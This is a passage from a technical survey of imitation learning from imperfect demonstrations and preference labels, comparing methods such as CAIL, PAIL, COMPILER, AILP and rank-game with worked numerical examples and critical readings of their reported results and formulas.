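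CAIL lowers a pair's weight if counting that pair more heavily would make the reward put the ranked trajectories in the wrong order. The ranking affects the discriminator only through these weights. But CAIL still compares the ranking with a reward that changes during training, so it only partly avoids the conflict between preferences and discriminators. Zhang and colleagues proved that the ranking loss never rises from one update to the next, provided that steps which improve imitation also tend to improve the ranking, which depends on the demonstrations.

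Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL in four environments, including one where a real robot arm had to carry a bottle around an obstacle. CAIL had the highest average return in all four. Its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant on the real arm and on Reacher, but not on Ant or a simulated arm. When they removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data, CAIL still did best, and its lead was significant.

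### PAIL: a separate reward chooses the demonstrations

*Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIL, which separates preference learning from imitation more completely by training a preference reward and a discriminator as different networks. PAIL needs imperfect demonstrations, pairwise preference labels and an environment to practise in.

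1. **Fit the preference reward.** A teacher compares segments of the demonstrations, and several reward networks learn from the labels through the Bradley-Terry model.
2. **Weight the demonstrations.** Each whole trajectory receives a weight proportional to exp(R(τ) / β), where R(τ) is its discounted return under the preference reward and β is a temperature. Among all possible weightings, this one maximises the average return plus β times the entropy of the weights.
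3. **Imitate.** The discriminator compares the weighted demonstrations with the agent's stored experience, and SAC trains the agent on the discriminator's output.
4. **Add the agent's best work.** Every 100,000 steps, the three recent trajectories with the highest preference return join the demonstrations. The teacher then labels more segments from the enlarged collection, and the weights change accordingly.

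Step 4 resembles Jing and colleagues' loop, except that selection is based on a learned reward and the original demonstrations are kept. This step also allows the agent to surpass its demonstrators. On the Walker2d task, PAIL with weights alone only came close to the best original demonstration, while the full version went well beyond it.

The agent never trains on the preference reward, which only has to rank ten demonstrations. That is much easier than scoring everything an agent might do. With few labels, the reward is reliable only on data similar to what the teacher saw. After 60 labels on Walker2d, its correlation with the true reward was 0.91 on the demonstrations but 0.65 on the behaviour that PEBBLE's agent had produced in training. On the cheetah run task, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.12. PEBBLE trains its agent directly on a preference reward. With 60 labels, that reward's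 correlation with the true reward on its own agent's behaviour was only 0.10 on Walker2d and 0.17 on cheetah run.

### Choosing the temperature

At a low β nearly all the weight goes to one trajectory, while at a very high β all demonstrations count equally. Cao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best demonstrator in the collection. Apart from the usual estimation and training errors, it has two parts:

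(4 / (1 − γ)) · [ N · exp(−gap / β) + exp(spread / β) − 1 ]

N is the number of trajectories from other demonstrators. The gap is the preference return of the best demonstrator's top trajectory minus that of the top trajectory from anyone else. The first term measures how much poor behaviour remains in the mixture, and it shrinks as β falls. The spread is the best demonstrator's highest return minus their lowest. If one person opens the window twice and one recording happens to score higher, a low β makes the agent copy that recording instead of the person's general way of doing the task. The second term, exp(spread / β) − 1, measures this distortion and shrinks as β rises.

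Suppose the best demonstrator's two trajectories have preference returns of 5 and 4, and another demonstrator's trajectory has a return of 1. The gap between the demonstrators is 5 − 1 = 4, and the spread within the best demonstrator's trajectories is 5 − 4 = 1.

| β | Weights on the three trajectories | Poor behaviour term | Distortion term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.6 |
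| 1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| 3.5 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The sum is lowest near β = 3.5, at about 0.65. This explains why an intermediate temperature is best, but the bound is too loose to predict performance. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy's return can exceed 1 / (1 − γ), but here the bound allows a shortfall of 2.6 times that. In the experiments, performance on one Walker2d dataset peaked at β = 7 and β = 15 and declined gradually above 15. Cao and colleagues describe PAIL as robust to the choice of β, though they used values from 7 to 50 for different datasets.

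### What the 73.2% compares

The main experiments used five MuJoCo tasks, each with low-, medium- and high-quality demonstrations, and three tasks from DMControl, another set of simulated bodies. Each of the 18 datasets contained ten trajectories recorded from partly trained agents, and a simulated teacher supplied the preference labels. The table gives average returns, scaled so that on MuJoCo 0 is the return of the worst trajectory seen while training an agent on the true reward, and 1 is the return of the best. MCE-IRL is PAIL's imitation method without preferences. SAIL weights demonstrations by its discriminator's output and trains its agent with TRPO or SAC. AILP, Taranovic and colleagues' method, trains one discriminator on both demonstrations and preferences.

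| Method | Needs | MuJoCo, 60 labels | DMControl, 60 labels | MuJoCo, 1,400 labels | DMControl, 1,400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE-IRL | Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.41 | – | – |
| SAIL with TRPO | Demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.12 | – | – |
| SAIL with SAC | Demonstrations | 0.49 | 0.38 | – | – |
| PEBBLE | Preferences | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| PEBBLE after cloning | Both | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
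| AILP | Both | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| PAIL | Both | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With 60 labels, PAIL had the highest return on all 18 datasets and beat the best original demonstration on 16 of them. Cao and colleagues report an average gain of 73.2% over earlier methods, but most of this figure is not a comparison with AILP, one of the six baselines. It matches the gain over the baseline with the best average return on each benchmark, weighted by number of datasets. That baseline is SAIL with SAC on MuJoCo (75.5% gain, 15 datasets) and AILP on DMControl (61.8% gain, three datasets). Compared with the best baseline on each individual dataset, PAIL's average return is about 34% higher. This is still a large margin, and it more fairly describes the gain from switching from the best alternative for a given task.

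The comparison with AILP may understate how well AILP can perform. AILP's code was not public, so Cao and colleagues wrote their own version with the settings from the original paper, and this version did slightly worse on average with 1,400 labels than with 60. However, Brown and colleagues also found that their own method, which fits a reward to both preferences and ranked demonstrations, beat AILP by a considerable margin on every task they tried.

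PAIL needs very few labels. On the medium-quality Walker2d dataset, two labels raised the scaled return by almost 0.4 compared with none, and performance levelled off at about 20 labels. PEBBLE benefited much more from extra labels, at least on DMControl. With 1,400 labels it equalled PAIL on one of the three DMControl tasks, and the version of PEBBLE that starts by cloning the demonstrations equalled PAIL on two. That version also beat PAIL on two of the Half Cheetah datasets.

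In a smaller navigation task, preference labels helped an agent outperform the demonstrations. The agent had to reach a target without leaving a circle, and some demonstrators had stayed safely away from the edge instead of reaching targets near it. An agent that imitated all 600 demonstrations equally reached 46% of the targets inside the circle, compared with 58% in the demonstrations. PAIL reached 87% after 500 labels and left the circle in fewer than 2% of attempts. PEBBLE reached almost none and left the circle in 75%.

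PAIL weights whole trajectories, so it can't copy the good half of a demonstration and ignore the rest. CAIL weights individual pairs and could do this in principle, but Cao and colleagues argue that accurate weights for pairs are much harder to learn. They also write that CAIL cannot handle collections without any optimal demonstrations, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result on Ant. Cao and colleagues did not include CAIL in their experiments.

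### When the preferred demonstrations are mostly bad

A demonstration can win a comparison without being good. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied an annotator who can tell an expert's trajectory from a non-expert's, but chooses at random when both come from experts or both from non-experts. The winners of all comparisons go into one set and the losers into another.

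Let α be the share of expert trajectories in the original pool. A winner is non-expert only if both trajectories in its pair are, so the winning pile has an expert share of 1 − (1 − α)², or 2α − α². A loser is expert only if both trajectories are, so the losing pile has an expert share of α². If 10% of the pool is expert, the winning pile is 19% expert and the losing pile is 1% expert. An agent that imitated the winners would therefore copy non-experts 81% of the time.

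However, the two piles contain the same two ingredients in different proportions, so it is possible to solve for the expert's occupancy measure:

ρ_expert = ((1 + α) / 2α) · ρ_winners − ((1 − α) / 2α) · ρ_losers

When α is 0.1, this is 5.5 times the winners minus 4.5 times the losers. The expert content is 5.5 × 0.19 − 4.5 × 0.01 = 1, and the non-expert content cancels.

Training a discriminator on negative quantities of data leads to overfitting, so Cai and colleagues moved the negative term to the other side of the comparison. The discriminator compares the winning pile with a blend of the losing pile and the agent's own data (82% and 18% in the example). The blend matches the winning pile only when the agent supplies the expert behaviour that the losing pile lacks, so the agent has to act like the expert to fool the discriminator. The method is called COMPILER, and a variant estimates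 α when it is unknown.

Cai and colleagues tested COMPILER on four MuJoCo tasks with 100 trajectories each. With 10% expert data, COMPILER scored 923 on Half Cheetah, compared with 862 for GAIL trained on the winners, 729 for CAIL and 1,195 for GAIL trained on expert data alone. On Walker2d the scores were, in the same order, 3,343, 2,884, 2,024 and 3,470. T-REX, which fits a reward to the comparisons and then trains an agent on it, did far worse on both tasks because it assumes every winner is better than every loser. CAIL caught up as the expert share grew, and at 50% it was slightly ahead on Hopper and Swimmer. They built the piles directly from the formulas, so no annotator mistook a non-expert for an expert. In a robustness test, varying α by up to 5% reduced performance by at most 4%.

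### Finding good demonstrations without preference labels

Some recent methods try to improve the positive examples without asking anyone to compare behaviour. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, changed the discriminator's objective to discount demonstrations that resemble the agent's current behaviour. Early in training the agent performs poorly, so these are mostly poor demonstrations, and the agent imitates the better ones that remain. *SD2AIL* (2025) adds synthetic demonstrations to the positive set using a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step.

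*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the identity of the demonstrator instead. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, as Cai and colleagues' two piles do. A network learns to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and the method alternates between scoring the pairs and estimating each demonstrator's skill. This separates the two kinds of behaviour but does not show which kind is good, so an expert checks a few pairs. Pan and colleagues used five checks, but one worked about as well.

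The experiments used six simulated demonstrators, each a blend of a fully trained agent and an early version of it. When the demonstrators acted well between 10% and 90% of the time, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on Ant. GAIL scored 1,387 on the same data and 5,660 on the good part alone. When all six acted well only 5% to 15% of the time, LEOS-IL scored 5,932 on Ant, but on Half Cheetah it scored 7,335, well below the 9,194 that GAIL scored on the good part alone. LEOS-IL treats a fixed fraction of the data as good during its final stage, and the experimenters helped it by setting that fraction to the true average.

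If such methods work on real data, preference labels may be unnecessary for sorting demonstrations from people of different skill. Pan and colleagues discuss PAIL but did not run it, so there is no direct comparison. It is also unclear how either method would handle human demonstrators. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents for their tuning study and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may do badly on human ones.

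### When the demonstrator's actions no longer work

Even a good demonstration can be unsuitable as a positive example if the agent's body or surroundings differ from the demonstrator's. If gravity doubles, the actions that kept the demonstrator upright will make the agent fall, although the positions it should pass through are much the same. *Learning Policy from Suboptimal Demonstrations under Transition Dynamic Mismatch* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with preference-based Indirect Imitation Learning, or P-I2L. The method needs a full ranking of a few demonstrations (six to 13 in the experiments), but the demonstrations need to record only states.

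In P-I2L, a separate network scores the agent's own trajectories by how closely the states they visit match those in the top-ranked demonstration, and a buffer keeps the ten best. The discriminator uses these ten as positive examples, so the agent imitates actions that work in its own environment. P-I2L also applies a Bradley-Terry loss on the ranking to the reward inside the discriminator, so preferences help train the reward as well as choose the examples.

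Kim and colleagues tested P-I2L on three MuJoCo robots after doubling the gravity, doubling the density or tripling the joint friction. It beat the best demonstration in all nine combinations of robot and change, and beat the other methods in seven. They also tested a simpler version, P-AIRL, on two robots with unchanged physics, and it beat the best demonstration on both. Without the ranking loss, P-AIRL is ordinary AIRL, which matched the demonstrations on Hopper but fell about 40% short of them on Walker. The improvement in these tests therefore came from training the discriminator's reward on the ranking.

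## Can one discriminator learn from demonstrations and preferences together?

Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP) trains one discriminator on demonstrations and preference labels, and uses its output to reward the agent. Taranovic and colleagues designed it to work with either kind of feedback or both, and to take in more of either as training continues. In their main experiments, they gave it one demonstration and a steady supply of labels on the agent's own behaviour. AILP trains the discriminator directly on the labels, so a comparison of two failed attempts can change the reward for both, whereas PAIL uses labels only to select and weight the demonstrations its discriminator learns from.

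### How the labels and the discriminator conflict

Suppose a teacher compares two one-step clips from the earlier example's state, where the expert picks action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and prefers the clip that shows A. Let φ(s, a) be the network's estimate of the log density ratio, so the discriminator's output D is the logistic function of φ. The simplest way to add preferences would be to use φ as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

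With the log ratios calculated earlier, the model predicts that the teacher will prefer A with probability 0.80 when the agent picks each action half the time. The predicted probability falls to 0.50 when the agent matches the expert, and to 0.31 if the agent picks A 90% of the time, which is more often than the expert does.

The discriminator is correct in all three cases. But in the last one, a preference loss on the same output would push A's score back up, so the two losses would conflict just when the agent needs correcting. Taranovic and colleagues call the discriminator's output a "differential reward", in contrast to the static reward that preferences require.

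### Removing the agent from the score

The agent's influence on φ is easy to remove because the algorithm knows the agent's policy. Write q(a | s) for the expert's probability of choosing action a, and πₖ(a | s) for that of the agent whose behaviour the discriminator is currently judging. If the two visit the state equally often, an ideal discriminator gives

φ(s, a) = log q(a | s) − log πₖ(a | s)

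Adding the agent's log-probability leaves a reward that depends only on the expert:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) + log πₖ(a | s) = log q(a | s)

For action A and an agent at 50%, this is 0.47 − 0.69 = −0.22, the logarithm of 0.8. In the table, the result is the same at every stage of training, apart from rounding.

| Agent's probability of A | φ for A and B | Agent's log-probability of A and B | Corrected reward for A and B |
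|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47, −0.92 | −0.69, −0.69 | −0.22, −1.61 |
| 80%, matching the expert | 0, 0 | −0.22, −1.61 | −0.22, −1.61 |
| 90% | −0.12, 0.69 | −0.11, −2.30 | −0.22, −1.61 |

A now scores 1.39 more than B whatever the agent does, so the teacher's label never contradicts an ideal discriminator. The return of a whole trajectory, R, is the sum of these rewards. It measures how likely the expert would be to choose the same actions in the same states. This suits the assumption that Taranovic and colleagues make about the teacher, who prefers whichever trajectory is likelier under the expert's policy. (Their simulated teacher actually ranks trajectories by true return, which can give a different order.)

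The formulas printed in the AILP paper are inconsistent about the sign of φ. The reward formula subtracts φ, which is right if φ is the log ratio of agent to expert, but the loss that trains φ produces the log ratio of expert to agent. Used together as printed, they would give A a reward of −1.16 and B a reward of 0.22 when the agent is at 50%, which would steer the agent away from the expert. AILP does learn its tasks, so the code presumably uses one sign throughout. Here φ is always the log ratio of expert to agent.

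### Where the correction comes from

The same correction follows from the objective that AIRL and AILP share, which is to minimise the KL divergence of the agent's trajectories from the expert's. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its first state, of each action and of each state that results. The agent and the expert act in the same environment, so everything except the actions cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

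KL = E_π[ Σₜ ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log q(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Adding and subtracting log πₖ, the log-probability under the policy that trained the discriminator, splits each term into two differences. One is log πₖ − log q, which is −φ. The other is log π − log πₖ. Reversing the sign gives a quantity for the new policy π to maximise:

J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ ( φ(sₜ, aₜ) + log πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] + H(π)

The terms inside the sum are the corrected reward, and H(π) is the policy's entropy over the trajectory.

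Arenz and Neumann (2020) had introduced this step in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* for a different purpose, to keep imitation stable even when the agent changes a lot between discriminator updates. They proved that with an ideal discriminator, any policy that scores higher on J than πₖ is also closer to the expert in KL divergence, however large the update. In the two-action example, maximising J moves the agent from 50% to exactly 80% in a single update, and the agent stays there.

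The corrected reward plays the same role as f in AIRL. But Fu and colleagues built the agent's probabilities into AIRL's discriminator, whereas AILP leaves its own unrestricted and adds the log-probability afterwards. Taranovic and colleagues tried AIRL's discriminator with SAC, but it performed poorly, as it had for Orsini and colleagues.

### Two ways in which the reward still moves

The correction is exact only if the agent and the expert reach each state equally often. Otherwise it contains the same extra term as AIRL's f, as Arenz and Neumann show:

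φ(s, a) + log πₖ(a | s) = log q(a | s) + log( expert's frequency of s / agent's frequency of s )

AILP's derivation leaves out the last term. That term makes no difference when the teacher compares two actions in one state, but most labels compare trajectories that pass through different states. Suppose one clip shows action B in a state that the expert visits five times as often as the agent. Its corrected reward is −1.61 + 1.61 = 0, which is higher than the −0.22 for action A in a state that both visit equally often. As the agent learns to reach the first state more often, the reward for that clip falls towards −1.61 and the order reverses.

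*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes an adaptation of AILP in which this term should disappear. The adaptation generates traffic for training a self-driving agent and treats everything after the starting situation as a single action. The generator has no influence over the starting situation, so it cannot visit some states more often than the recorded traffic does.

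A second discrepancy arises because AILP, like Discriminator-Actor-Critic, uses stored data, so it compares the expert with a mixture of the agent's past policies. In the earlier stored-data example, the agent picks A 80% of the time but the stored data contains A only 65% of the time, so φ is 0.21 for A and −0.56 for B. Adding the current policy's log-probabilities gives −0.02 and −2.17, so the gap between the actions is 2.15 instead of 1.39. The actions are still ranked correctly here, but the ranking could reverse if the policy had changed more since it produced the stored data.

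### One network, two losses

The demonstration loss is the usual discriminator loss, with σ for the logistic function:

L_dem = −E_expert[log σ(φ(s, a))] − E_agent[log(1 − σ(φ(s, a)))]

For preferences, AILP replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a hinge loss, which, like CAIL's ranking loss, ignores pairs that are already in the right order. As Taranovic and colleagues describe it, the loss for each pair is

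L_pref = max(0, R(rejected) − R(preferred))

where both returns use the corrected reward. The total is L_dem + αL_pref, and α sets how much the preferences count.

The table compares this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss, which Taranovic and colleagues call the sigmoid loss. "Push" is how strongly each loss widens the gap between the two returns.

| Preferred return minus rejected return | Sigmoid loss | Sigmoid push | Hinge loss | Hinge push |
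|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 |

The losses are almost the same when the returns are far apart. They differ most for trajectories of similar quality, where the sigmoid loss keeps updating the network even after it has ranked them correctly.

That extra pressure does little harm to a separate reward network, where only the order and rough spacing of the returns matter. In AILP, the same network also estimates a density ratio, which has one correct value. In the two-action example, the correct gap between A and B is 1.39. At that gap, the hinge loss is zero, but the sigmoid loss still pushes the actions apart with a strength of 0.2. If the teacher's labels agree with the expert's probabilities, an ideal φ therefore minimises both of AILP's losses, whereas using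 the sigmoid loss would force a compromise between fitting the demonstrations and fitting the preferences.

The preference labels contribute most where the demonstrations contain no information. For example, the demonstration loss cannot reliably rank the two failed attempts at the window. A label that ranks the half-open window higher lets the agent learn to favor that attempt over the other.

When demonstrations are poor, the two losses conflict even in theory. Suppose the teacher prefers action A, but the demonstrator chose it only 30% of the time and chose B otherwise. The demonstration loss favours B, and the hinge loss raises A's score only until the two actions tie, when the agent would pick A half the time. However large α is, a label on this state alone can't push A's share above half, unless the code uses the common form of hinge loss that also penalises correct rankings with a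 gap below 1, which would raise the limit to 73%. Labels on longer trajectories may help more, because the network generalises from one state to others.

### The training loop

AILP begins with the same exploration phase as PEBBLE, in which the agent practises reaching as many different states as possible. Training then repeats four steps.

1. **Collect feedback.** Every 5,000 environment steps, a simulated teacher adds 20 preference labels. The algorithm samples a batch of trajectory pairs and asks about those whose outcome the current reward predicts with the least confidence.
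2. **Update φ.** Every 20 environment steps, the network trains on the demonstrations, a sample of the agent's stored experience and up to 300 preference labels.
3. **Relabel the stored experience.** The algorithm recomputes the old rewards with the new φ.
4. **Update the policy.** SAC trains the agent on the relabelled experience, and the agent's new behaviour supplies the next comparisons.

PEBBLE updates its reward only when new labels arrive. AILP has to update φ far more often because the correct density ratio changes with the policy. To limit the computation, it uses a small network with two layers of 64 units, whereas PEBBLE uses three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. Taranovic and colleagues found no benefit from training several copies of φ.

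The limit of 300 labels is also partly meant to save computation. At 20 labels per round, it covers only the last 75,000 steps. Taranovic and colleagues add that labels on much older policies probably contribute little. Those labels would remain valid under a static reward, but they compare behaviour that the agent may no longer produce.

Taranovic and colleagues wanted their rule for choosing pairs to find significantly different trajectories, but it favors pairs whose ranking under the reward is least certain. Those pairs have nearly equal estimated returns, and the sigmoid and hinge losses differ most on them. If the estimates are accurate, they may also be the hardest pairs for a human to judge.

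### The agent trains without the correction

AILP uses the corrected reward to compare trajectories, but its agent trains on φ alone. When the agent also trained on the correction, its log-probability quickly dominated the reward, and SAC's critic could no longer estimate the part that came from φ.

This is partly because the policy is a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, so its log-probabilities are really log densities, which have no upper or lower limit. If each of the robot arm's four action numbers has a standard deviation of 0.05, the log density is about 8.3 at the policy's preferred action and −9.7 at an action three standard deviations away in every dimension. By comparison, φ stays between −4.6 and 4.6 as long as the discriminator's output is between 0.01 and 0.99. The range of log densities grows as these standard deviations shrink.

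Leaving the term out changes the objective. The derivation's J can also be written as

J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − (KL divergence of π from πₖ, summed over the states visited)

The second term penalises large changes to the policy, although the paper prints it with a plus sign. AILP drops it but keeps SAC's entropy bonus. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this should affect only the speed of learning, because the penalty shifts as the policy changes and so does not keep it close to any fixed policy.

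The two-action example supports this argument on one condition. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts at 50% if the discriminator is always ideal. In a full update, the agent finds the best policy for the current φ before the discriminator changes.

| What the agent maximises | Probability of A after one full update | Where small updates settle |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward plus entropy | 80% | 80% |
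| φ alone | 100% | 80% |
| φ plus 0.1 × entropy | Over 99.99% | 78% |

The last row uses AILP's initial entropy weight. Without the penalty, a full update overshoots, and the next one sends the agent to almost 0%. Small updates avoid these swings, and AILP's frequent updates to φ help keep the discriminator up to date with the agent. But Arenz and Neumann's guarantee for large updates no longer applies, so AILP trains its agent much as other adversarial methods do.

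The entropy bonus also slightly changes where the agent settles, from 80% to 78%. With an entropy weight of 1, it would settle at 67%. AILP's objective therefore affects the final policy as well as the speed of learning, though its effect on the final policy is small when the entropy weight is low.

The preferences still affect the agent, because any increase in an action's corrected reward raises its φ by the same amount. With small updates and little entropy bonus, the agent stops changing when φ is equal for all actions in a state. The agent's log-probabilities then match the corrected reward, apart from a constant.

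### Results on six manipulation tasks

Taranovic and colleagues tested AILP on six Meta-World tasks: pressing a button, closing a drawer, and opening and closing a door and a window. They ran each method with ten random seeds per task and measured success over ten attempts at a time. They combined results across tasks using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This makes the curves less sensitive to outliers, but it can also hide complete failure on one task, since that task's ten runs could all fall in the discarded bottom quarter of the 60.

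Each baseline used some of the same feedback:

| Method | Expert demonstration | Preference labels | How it uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL with SAC | One | None | Trains the agent on φ, without a preference loss |
| PEBBLE | None | Yes | Fits a separate reward network |
| Cloning, then PEBBLE | One | Yes | Copies the demonstration first, then learns from labels |
| D-REX, then PEBBLE | One | Yes | Adds noise to a cloned policy to generate the first preferences |
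| AILP | One | Yes | Trains φ on both |

With one demonstration and the labels, AILP learned all six tasks, much faster than the baselines. The demonstration helped most at the beginning. AIRL with SAC stopped improving early, at a low success rate. On the window-opening task, a single demonstration led to 55% success without labels and 96.7% with them, but the labels alone led to 98.3%. For this task at least, the demonstration mainly sped up learning and did not raise the final success rate.

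The comparison of speed leaves out the initial exploration phase, which was the same for every method that did not begin with cloning. The omission therefore favours AILP over the version of PEBBLE that starts from a cloned policy, which had no such phase, but not over plain PEBBLE. At 20 labels every 5,000 steps, a run of 800,000 steps uses about 3,200 labels, several times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected from people for each of their robotics tasks.

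AILP also learned successfully with one imperfect demonstration, and did better than with none. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained agents that on average could not finish the task and whose returns were between 19% and 72% of the expert's.

The results on two additional tasks were less clear. In lever pull, the agent that supplied the demonstration succeeded in only 22% of its attempts, and all methods struggled. AILP surpassed its demonstrator, but its average success rate stayed below 50% and varied widely between runs. On Half Cheetah, PEBBLE and its cloned version learned faster at first, and AILP only caught up by the end. Taranovic and colleagues note that adversarial methods do better when the demonstrations contain only every 20th step, a common practice they avoided to keep the comparison fair.

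### Which parts of the repair matter

Two ablations tested the preference loss on the six main tasks, each changing one part of it. The first kept the corrected reward but replaced the hinge loss with the sigmoid loss. The agent learned less well and less steadily, which Taranovic and colleagues attribute to the sigmoid loss forcing apart trajectories of similar quality. The second kept the hinge loss but compared trajectories by φ alone. It also performed poorly, as expected from the conflict between a changing score and fixed labels.

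The second result is the best evidence that the correction helps, since nothing else changed. It also suggests that even an approximate correction can help, because AILP does not account for the difference in state frequencies or the age of its stored data.

A further experiment varied α from 0.1 to 100. At 0.1, AILP performed much like AIRL with SAC, as if it had no preference labels. At 100, it performed much like AILP without demonstrations. The same pattern appeared with imperfect demonstrations. A single network can therefore combine the two kinds of feedback, but only if α keeps either loss from dominating. The right value may depend on the teacher and the task.

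*Residual Reward Models* avoids the moving reward more simply, by finishing the adversarial stage before preference learning begins. It trains an AIRL discriminator on demonstrations, freezes the resulting reward, and then uses labels to learn an addition to it, so the two losses are never optimized together. However, it needs more data before the first label. It used 50 demonstrations for each task in which the agent observes the state directly, up to 500 for tasks with camera images, and a million environment steps to train the discriminator. AILP's main experiments used one demonstration.

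### What the experiments leave open

Taranovic and colleagues say the number of environment steps their method needs is a limitation for real robots. At ten steps a second, 800,000 steps would take about 22 hours, not counting the initial exploration or the time to reset the task after each attempt.

They also used no human labels, and they planned to extend AILP to pairs that people find too similar to compare. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Preferences*, an undated outline for a bachelor's thesis supervised by Taranovic at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes to adapt AILP to collect human feedback on simulated and physical robots.

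Human demonstrations could cause a separate problem. AILP rewards the agent with the log density ratio, which Orsini and colleagues found to be the best formula when trained agents supplied the demonstrations. With human demonstrations, GAIL's formula did better, though their human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. They suspect this is because people pause and vary their speed in ways that an agent cannot reproduce exactly. The log ratio corresponds to a KL divergence, which can penalise such mismatches without limit, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL's formula is bounded. AILP cannot simply switch formulas for its comparisons, because adding the agent's log-probability removes the agent's influence from the score only when the score is a log ratio.

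## Can imitation be rewritten as a ranking problem?

AILP needs two losses because it treats demonstrations and preference labels as different kinds of data. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) proposed treating both as rankings, with a demonstration ranking the expert's behaviour above the agent's current behaviour. Its framework, rank-game, has two players. The reward player looks for a reward function that agrees with every ranking in a dataset, and the policy player learns to maximise that reward in the environment.

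Rank-game needs at least one expert trajectory, which may contain states without actions. Rankings of other trajectories are optional, but they must exist before training starts because nobody labels the agent's behaviour during training.

A "behaviour" here is an occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. A reward function R satisfies a ranking if the worse behaviour's average reward is no higher than the better one's:

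E_worse[R(s, a)] ≤ E_better[R(s, a)]

### Two older approaches as special cases

Suppose the dataset contains only one ranking, which places the expert above the current agent, and the reward player makes the gap between them as large as it can. The game is then

min over π, max over R:  E_expert[R(s, a)] − E_π[R(s, a)]

This is the classical form of IRL. Doubling R doubles the gap, so something has to limit the reward player. GAIL and related methods add a penalty on R that turns the largest gap into a particular divergence.

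If the dataset contains only stored, ranked trajectories and none of the rankings involves the agent, the game with the Bradley-Terry loss reduces to the two-stage method T-REX.

Maximising the gap works badly when both kinds of ranking are present. It would push the rewards for the two failed attempts, the half-open window and the complete miss, as far apart as the penalty allowed, although the half-open window is only somewhat better. In their Microsoft Research post, the team asked whether IRL has to consider the worst-case gap, and found that a reward function that only gets the rankings right leaves room for preferences.

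### A target for each side of the ranking

Sikchi and colleagues replaced the largest gap with a gap of fixed size, k. Their loss, L_k, is a regression that pulls the reward towards 0 on the worse behaviour and towards k on the better one:

L_k = E_worse[R(s, a)²] + E_better[(R(s, a) − k)²]

The best reward for one pair follows from a short calculation. Suppose a state-action pair has frequency p under the expert and q under the agent. Its contribution to the loss is p(R − k)² + qR², and setting the derivative to zero gives

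R(s, a) = k · p / (p + q)

The fraction p / (p + q) is the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator, D, so with this single ranking the ideal reward is k times D. In the two-action example, if k is 10 and the agent picks each action half the time, the ideal reward is 6.15 for action A and 2.86 for action B.

So rank-game with only an expert is still an adversarial method, and its reward still changes as the agent does. Researchers had already used a similar loss to train image generators. With k set to 1 and fixed rewards instead of learned ones, the method becomes SQIL, an earlier algorithm that assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's data and 0 to the agent's.

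The main practical difference is that the reward here stays between 0 and k, whereas GAIL's has no upper limit. Sikchi and colleagues argue on their project page that large rewards make optimisation less smooth, while small ones leave so little difference between the values of good and bad actions that errors in the critic can hide it. In a test of several values of k, 10 worked best. Because the reward, k · D, is never negative, it also favours long episodes, as GAIL's does. Sikchi and colleagues add absorbing states to counter this.

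### What further rankings do to the reward

L_k can take in more rankings because each one simply adds two regression targets. Suppose the dataset ranks the agent lowest, a stored half-open attempt above it and the expert at the top. The half-open attempt wins one comparison and loses another, so the loss pulls its reward towards k in one and towards 0 in the other, which has the same effect as a target of k/2. With any number of behaviours, the ideal reward is an average of their targets, weighted by how often each behaviour visits the state-action pair:

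R(s, a) = Σᵢ kᵢρᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ ρᵢ(s, a)

The table shows how adding the half-open attempt changes the reward when k is 10 and the behaviours listed visit a state equally often.

| Behaviours that visit the state | Reward from the expert's ranking alone | Reward with the half-open attempt added |
|---|---|---|
| Half-open attempt only | No target | 5 |
| Half-open attempt and agent | 0 | 2.5 |
| Expert and agent | 5 | 5 |
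| Expert and half-open attempt | 10 | 7.5 |

The benefit appears in the first two rows, where an agent that has never touched the handle now has a reason to push the window halfway. As it learns to do so, the reward for those states falls from 5 towards 2.5 and below, while states that only the expert visits keep a reward of 10. The rankings do not change, but L_k attaches the targets to behaviours, so the reward for a given state can change throughout training.

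The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the reward falls where the expert's states overlap with those of a worse behaviour, which can make the gap between expert and agent smaller than k. Sikchi and colleagues show that added rankings can widen or narrow the effective gap. They expected good rankings to make up for a smaller gap by making the policy easier to train, and in their experiments final performance was no worse.

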